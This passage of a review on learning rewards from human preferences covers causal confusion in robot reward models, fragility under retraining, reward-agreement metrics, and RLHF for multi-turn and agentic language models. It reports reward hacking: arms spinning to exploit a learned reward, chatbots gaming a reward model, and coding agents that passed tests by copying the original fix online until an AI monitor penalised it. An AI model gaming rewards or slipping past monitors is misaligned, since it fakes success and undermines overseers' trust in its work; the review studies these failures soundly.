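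Results also depend on which policy is reported. Hejna and colleagues and Cho and colleagues report each method's best stretch of training, while Choi and colleagues average over the last five policies. Finding the best stretch requires the true success rate, which someone with only recordings and human answers can't measure. An average over the final policies is therefore closer to what they would get.

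## When does a learned reward lead the agent astray?

A reward model learns from behaviour that people have judged. The agent then searches for the behaviour the model scores highest, which may be very different from anything people saw. If the model scores some unfamiliar behaviour too highly, the agent is rewarded for doing more of it.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, the researchers fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons supplied by a program and tested it on 1,770 others. They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one, with three runs each.

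| Task | Correct on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't cause the failures. In the reaching task, the failing policy folded the arm up and spun it very fast. It scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy that usually reached the target.

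The reward model's high accuracy on the test comparisons didn't reveal the problem because those comparisons showed the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Suppose one recorded step in 10,000 shows fast spinning, and the model overrates such steps by 50 points but is exact everywhere else. Its average error on the recordings is 0.005 points per step, but its error is 50 points at every step for an agent that spins fast all the time.

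Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best one. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but in the example, how low it must be depends on how rare spinning is in the data. If spinning made up one step in a million, the average error would be a hundred times smaller and the agent would still spin. In a post about the paper, they caution that their analysis concerns the worst case and that it remains unclear how many failures in practice have this cause.

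### Rewarding a feature that only accompanies success

One source of such errors is causal confusion, in which a model treats a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour as the reason the behaviour is good. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so rewarding the spoon for being further back fitted most of the data as well as rewarding it for being closer to the mouth. The model learned something like the first rule, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

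In the reaching task, good runs had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model learned a small reward for speed. Speed can grow much more than the distance to the target can shrink, so once the arm began to spin, the reward for speed outweighed the reward for getting closer. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the model's input, the policy improved drastically. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the model needs.

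A learned reward can also fail when the reward model's inputs leave out too much. When the reward model for a feeding task couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The robot could therefore feed someone without observing the food, but learning what to reward required that information.

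A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always to the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

### Comparisons with stated reasons

A comparison records which trajectory a person prefers, but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses a fixed language model to turn the task description into a list of numbers, θ, and the reason into another, ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory τ into a list of the same length, φ(τ), and the reward is φ(τ)·θ.

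To separate what the reason explains from everything else, the method projects φ onto ψ:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This splits the reward into r∥ = φ∥·θ, the part in line with the reason, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, the remainder. For trajectories A and B, the main version minimises

loss = −ln P∥ + λ (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² + a penalty if r∥ makes up too much of the reward

where P∥ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice, calculated from r∥ alone. The loss thus favours explaining the choice by the stated reason and making the remainder equal for both trajectories. A looser version mainly encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥.

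Suppose φ consists of two numbers, the size and redness of the cube the robot picks up. Let the reward weights θ be (0.8, 0.6), and let ψ be (1, 0), which means the person's reason is size. The person prefers a trajectory with a large red cube, (1, 1), to one with a small blue cube, (0, 0). The rewards differ by 1.4, with 0.8 from size and 0.6 from redness. The usual loss falls if either contribution grows. ReCouPLe's loss also falls if the contribution from size grows, but it has a second term, here 0.36λ, that reaches zero only when redness contributes nothing.

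Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for the picking up and pulling tasks and blue for the placing and pushing tasks. They then swapped the colours and checked how often the reward model still ranked pairs correctly. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the tasks. Guessing would score 50.

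| Method | Position readings, two tasks | Position readings, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, separate model for each task | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Usual loss, shared model | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Usual loss plus a separate loss for reasons | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, main version | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

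With images, the separate models scored below 50% because they had learned to rely on colour, and reasons helped a great deal. But with position readings and four tasks, the main version beat the shared model without reasons by only 1.4 points, and the looser version did worse than the shared model.

These tests favoured the method because every comparison came with essentially the same reason, and the task description also mentioned the larger cube. In a harder test, the researchers varied the reasons and made the background colour misleading. After they swapped the backgrounds, separate models with the usual loss ranked 23% of pairs correctly on one pushing task and 11% on another, while the looser version of ReCouPLe ranked 79% and 90% correctly.

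Reasons also helped considerably when only a quarter of the comparisons had them. In the picking task with position readings, accuracy after the colour swap was 78%, compared with 82% when all the comparisons had reasons and 54% for a separate model with none.

Programs generated all these reasons from the true reward. Real people may give a reason that didn't determine their choice. If someone says she preferred a walk for its speed when she was responding to its smoothness, this loss would steer the model towards the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

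### Training a new agent on the finished reward

An agent that learns alongside a reward model can behave well even if the model is poor, because new comparisons keep correcting the model in the situations that agent reaches. A stricter test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari games, and McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later devoted a study to it, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

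Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated teacher made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied how much the first agent trained between rounds, from one million to eight million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. More training made the first agent run better, but the new agents ran worse. They plot this decline but don't state its size.

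The comparisons may have caused the decline. With eight million steps of practice, the first agent soon ran well, so most clips showed good running and few showed the transition from stumbling to running. A new agent starts by stumbling, and the reward model has learned little about that stage. This explanation is plausible but untested, and more practice didn't cause a similar decline in a small grid world.

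A second grid world shows another way retraining can fail. A narrow doorway connects an inside room, where the agent earns reward, to an outside room. The first agent usually stayed inside, so few comparisons covered the outside room, and a single reward network sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first, and the first agent's performance hardly changed.

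Someone who only needs the first agent can keep its policy and discard the learned reward. Testing the reward by training a new agent on it matters if they want to reuse the reward, for example with a better learning algorithm. This test takes a lot of compute, and without a true reward, a person has to judge the new agent's behaviour.

### Measuring how well two rewards agree

Retraining has another drawback. As Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out, a poor policy may reflect a weakness in the learning algorithm instead of the reward. A direct comparison of rewards avoids this. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how similarly a reward and a person rank pairs of trajectories:

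TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The same measure can also compare two rewards.

In the paper's example, a car earns 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option, driving with a 10% chance of crashing, earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward ranks this risky driving above parking, while a person would probably prefer parking. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

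The coefficient doesn't require a true reward. It also stays the same under positive rescaling, and under potential shaping if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for a grid world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and 93% of the time with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The group that didn't see it had only five people, and its standard error of 20 points implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other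 four almost never, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories people rank. If the driving example included only the three outcomes that are certain, the coefficient would be a perfect 1, although the reward still favours risky driving over parking. Rankings of such outcomes can't show that the penalty for a crash is too small. Rankings of ordinary runs also can't reveal a reward for spinning if none of the runs include spinning. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend trajectories with clearly different behaviour. In their grid world, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), using 400 preferences from a racing game, found that the coefficient predicts success reliably only above a certain number of preferences, and its main experiments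 had collected at most 40.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean that an agent will learn well. On the cheetah task, Kharyal and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.60 for R4's reward and 0.88 for PEBBLE's, but R4's agent did better.

EPIC, an older measure with a similar weakness, compares a learned reward with the true one step by step, after removing differences in scale and potential shaping. Tien and colleagues measured EPIC on the training data and found that rewards learned from faulty answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect answers. When they measured it on the trained agents' behaviour, the rewards learned from perfect answers were closer.

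The 2026 study also turned the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreements with tanh(αΔ), where Δ is how much higher the preferred trajectory's return is and α sets the sensitivity. When the model's returns strongly contradict a person's answer, this loss is nearly flat, so the answer has little influence on training. Under cross-entropy, such an answer continues to have a strong influence. In a racing game, agents trained with Soft-TAC averaged best laps of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy. On the moon lander they scored 20 points higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither loss can distinguish a true cause from a feature that accompanies it in every comparison.

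### How to limit the damage

The best supported remedy is to keep asking people questions while the agent learns. The endless Pong rallies of 2017 arose when people answered questions only at the start of training, and Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary exploits when feedback continued. Tien and colleagues gathered their comparisons before training, so in their main tests nobody could rate the spinning arm poorly. But the HalfCheetah rewards that failed to train a new agent had come from 50 rounds of questions. Continued feedback corrects the current agent's behavior but leaves errors in the reward that only another agent would find.

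Averaging several networks helps if their errors differ. Suppose the outside room in the grid world has 200 cells, and a network's errors there are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The largest error will be about 11, more than the highest true reward of 10. Averaging five independent networks reduces it to about 5, but if the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is still about 10.5. Tests by Driss and colleagues, in which agents had separate reward networks, suggest that networks trained on the same comparisons may well share their errors. If every network learns to reward a spoon for moving backwards, averaging won't remove that error. McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in the grid world, so their study doesn't show whether averaging would have prevented the decline on HalfCheetah.

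The agent can also receive a penalty for straying from the behaviour in the comparisons. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on KL divergence, which a second network estimated. Performance became even worse because the agent exploited errors in that estimate too. They still think another form of penalty might work. Kharyal and colleagues describe a reward-learning term that lowers the predicted reward for unfamiliar actions, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

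The strongest evidence for staying close to known behaviour is the "survival instinct" of pessimistic offline algorithms, which is their tendency to avoid actions that are poorly covered by the training data. This tendency protects the agent from a faulty reward only when there are few ways to fail while staying close to the data. If the data contain mostly mediocre behaviour, an agent that stays close to them may never discover anything much better.

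## How is whole-trajectory feedback used to train language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The run ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, so a complete response is a trajectory. People compare two responses to the same prompt, much as they compared two clips of a walker.

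### What changes when the trajectory is text

For language models, the reward model assigns one score, r(x, y), to a finished response y to a prompt x, instead of scoring each step. This score replaces the sum of step rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Scoring the whole text doesn't require assuming that its quality is the sum of the quality of each step. A summary can contradict itself even if each sentence is fine, and a model that scores the whole text can give it a lower score. But the language model then receives its only score after the last token. To help assign credit to individual tokens, Stiennon and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final score from unfinished text.

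Both responses start from the same prompt, so a person can't prefer one for its better starting position, as she might with clips cut from the middle of runs. The token the model picks also fully determines the next state. Under these conditions, summed reward and segment regret predict the same choices, so it hardly matters here which one better describes how people judge. The comparisons still leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but this is harmless because every response gets exactly one score, whatever its length, and the model can't choose its prompts.

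The last change is a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, a version already trained to imitate human-written examples. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the current model, π₀ the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the starting model gave probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and the current model gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The response has become six times as likely, and ln 6 is about 1.8. With β at 0.1, a score of 2 shrinks to 1.82. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's output varied and also keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training. Unlike the similar penalty that failed for the robot arms of Tien and colleagues, this one can be computed exactly, so the model has no estimation errors to exploit.

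Stiennon and colleagues used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to requests of all kinds. Their contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training.

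### When the conversation is the trajectory

Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit, a problem with a single decision, because the model gives one response to one prompt and receives one reward. In a conversation, the model makes a decision at every turn, and the other person's replies reintroduce randomness. Even so, people normally compare only responses to the final prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

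Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that comparing single turns misses what each turn leads to. A chatbot that asks for more details may look worse than one that answers at once, until it gives its better-informed answer. The researchers trained one simulated teacher on comparisons of whole lessons and another on comparisons of single turns. Google's Gemini Ultra, which had also supplied the training labels, then judged the results. It preferred the teacher trained on whole lessons 82% of the time with the larger of two language models, but only 55% of the time with the smaller one. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a judge's view of a whole conversation, but not that people share that view.

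Later experiments mostly use methods related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained agents for simulated negotiations and other social tasks. The average of the agents' scores for reaching the goal and for the relationship with the other party was 5.16 before any of this training. It was 5.34 after training on single turns, 5.43 and 5.45 with two methods that compare whole conversations, and 5.63 with their own method, which compares segments of a few turns.

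They give two reasons why training on whole conversations did worse than training on segments. The loss lowers the probability of every turn in a rejected conversation, including the good ones, and a conversation may have gone well only because the other party was easier to deal with. There is also a mathematical reason: the reward for each turn, like the reward for each of a walker's steps, contains an unknown constant, which cancels only if the preferred and rejected examples have the same number of turns. Whole conversations rarely do, but segments can be cut to equal length.

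The evidence is weaker than the argument. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and used the same model, GPT-4o, to locate the faulty turns, pick the segments and score the results. Their method also restarted conversations at the faulty turn to find better versions, while the whole-conversation methods started from the beginning, so the methods differed in more than the length of the text compared.

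Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSess*, trained chatbots to play characters such as Batman. They expected judgements of whole stretches of conversation to work better than judgements of single replies, because a character who ends every reply with a question may seem attentive each time but mechanical over ten turns. They used DPO and a ten-turn version of it on recorded pairs, and GRPO and a ten-turn version of it on fresh output. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The ten-turn version does the same with whole stretches of conversation. An AI judge supplied all the training signals, and people then rated the chatbots without knowing which was which.

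| Training | Unit judged | Average human rating | Average rating by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | – | 3.32 | 4.16 |
| Recorded pairs | One turn | 3.22 | 4.17 |
| Recorded pairs | Ten turns | 3.37 | 4.28 |
| Fresh output | One turn | 3.34 | 4.30 |
| Fresh output | Ten turns | 3.35 | 4.46 |

When the chatbot was trained on recorded pairs, human ratings were 0.15 higher for the longer unit than for single turns, but two thirds of that gap arose because training on single turns made the chatbot worse than before. When it was trained on fresh output, human ratings showed practically no difference, but the AI judge's ratings showed a clear one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this form of training fits the quirks of the judge. So far, the evidence that longer units produce better conversations comes more from AI judges than from people.

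Whole conversations are also harder to judge. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that comparing two long conversations takes much more time and effort than comparing two replies, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) says collecting such comparisons is often impractical. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did collect them, with more than 32,000 human annotations of conversations that mix text and images. Its reward models captured people's preferences better when they learned from single turns than from whole conversations. This can happen even if people care about the whole conversation, because a single verdict on many turns gives the learner little information.

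Reward hacking also occurs with longer trajectories. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward-model score of a model trained over whole simulated conversations kept rising, while its results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. The model learned some of the same tricks as one trained on single replies, such as asking several questions in one message.

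### Runs of tool-using agents

Language models now also act as agents that run commands, edit files and operate websites, often over dozens of steps. Whole-run comparisons are easy to get if a program can check the result. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) treats any run whose final code passes a set of tests as better than any run whose code fails, and uses these preferences in the Bradley–Terry model. Human judgments take far more work. For *OSReward* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge agents that operate computers, three people independently judged each run after reviewing every screenshot, every action and the agent's written reasoning.

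A verdict on such a run is weak evidence of how good each action was. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) labelled individual actions and found bad ones in successful runs and good ones in failed runs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gets finer feedback from users without asking them for it. An AI judge classified each message that the company's engineers sent to a coding assistant as approval, disapproval or neither. Saying "No, revert it" counts as disapproval, as does repeating a request in other words. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the messages showed disapproval and only 3.5% showed approval, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next task.

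The researchers then trained models on these conversations. Leaving out every run that had failed or been abandoned was not significantly better than imitating all of them. Leaving out only the rounds that users disliked made the model worse, lowering its average score on three programming benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because those rounds still contain much useful work. Training improved with a loss that makes disliked rounds less likely and approved ones more likely. The model trained this way solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. This is evidence for feedback on rounds, but it is not conclusive because the team did not report the obvious control, which is the same loss with one label per run.

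### Judging the outcome or each step

Researchers who train models to reason disagree on the same question. In mathematics, a trajectory is a written solution, and each step is a line of the argument. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of the scores for the steps.

With outcome rewards, credit assignment is as crude as it was for the walker. Suppose GRPO samples four solutions and two are right. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so after the usual scaling every token of a right solution gets +1 and every token of a wrong one gets −1. If a right solution contains a mistake that didn't affect the answer, training reinforces the mistake too.

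The best-known evidence for judging steps is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues in which people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a model trained on such labels outperformed models trained on final answers alone. The same review describes a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, in which models needed feedback on steps to reason correctly as well as reach correct answers. However, reward models trained only on outcomes in that study learned to approximate judgements of steps.

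Newer results strengthen the second finding. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models from several families with outcome rewards only, and the models improved on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in worked solutions. The stability of the gain depended on how well a model could already check steps. For agents, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reviews two studies in which models learned multi-stage search from a single reward at the end, and a third in which penalties for failed code along the way hurt performance.

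Scoring individual steps also causes problems. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that good step-level reward models are difficult to build, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that they can lead to needlessly long reasoning. This can happen because the step scores are added up. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right if it answers at once, and an 80% chance if it first writes ten correct but pointless lines. If each line earns 0.1 and a right answer earns 1, the padded solution averages 1.8 and the direct one 0.9.

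*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that process rewards are safe exactly when, in every situation, each action that maximises them also maximises the expected outcome. Potential shaping meets this condition, but arbitrary scores for steps that look good may not.

The strongest recent case for looking at how an agent got its result comes from the Qwen Team, which trained coding agents to fix bugs and rewarded them for passing tests. Some agents passed by finding the original programmers' fix online. The team therefore added an AI monitor that reads the whole run and penalises the tokens involved in such shortcuts. The table shows averages over three benchmarks, as percentages of attempts.

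| Result | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows that judging by outcome alone would have favoured the agent that cheated. However, the agent trained against the same monitor that defines a clean pass, so shortcuts the monitor can't detect count as honest work. The team therefore keeps adding newly discovered tricks to its list.

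This result doesn't support step-by-step scoring in general, because the monitor is used only to rule out certain conduct, while the tests measure whether the work is good. The newer evidence favours outcome rewards for problems where any honest method of reaching the answer is acceptable, since these rewards take little effort to produce and are hard to get wrong, but they aren't enough when the method matters.

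### How much of the judging people still do

In 2022, about 40 contractors supplied the rankings for Ouyang and colleagues. By contrast, the Qwen Team in 2026 described expert review as faithful and hard to game, but impossible to scale to the needs of training.

| Task | What supplies the verdict in training | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Tests, with an AI monitor | Labels for checking the AI judge that filters out bad tasks |
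| Building web pages | An AI judge that operates the page | Ratings for checking AI judges and finished models |
| Everyday coding help | An AI judge that interprets users' replies | The replies |
| Writing whole programs | An AI agent that runs and inspects the code | No verdicts on individual programs |

Only the third row's training signal starts with a person's reaction to what the model did, but an AI judge turns that reaction into a label.

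Two reports from the Chinese company StepFun describe a training stage called RLHF for models that hold spoken conversations. In the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), an AI reward model compares each response with a reference response in the same conversation and also applies written criteria. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same combination, with criteria such as staying consistent with what the user said earlier. People may have shaped these reward models, but they don't judge responses during training, so the "human feedback" in RLHF can be quite indirect.

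These accounts describe where people are involved but don't give the percentage of feedback they supply, and two Chinese companies can't represent the whole industry. They also raise the question of how well the substitutes match the people they replace. On web pages, the Qwen Team's AI judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with only 34% to 41% of nearly 16,000 individual human comparisons. The treatment of ties may explain part of the disagreement. Many errors average out in a ranking of models, but training uses each verdict individually. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations, which are the most laborious trajectories for people to judge.
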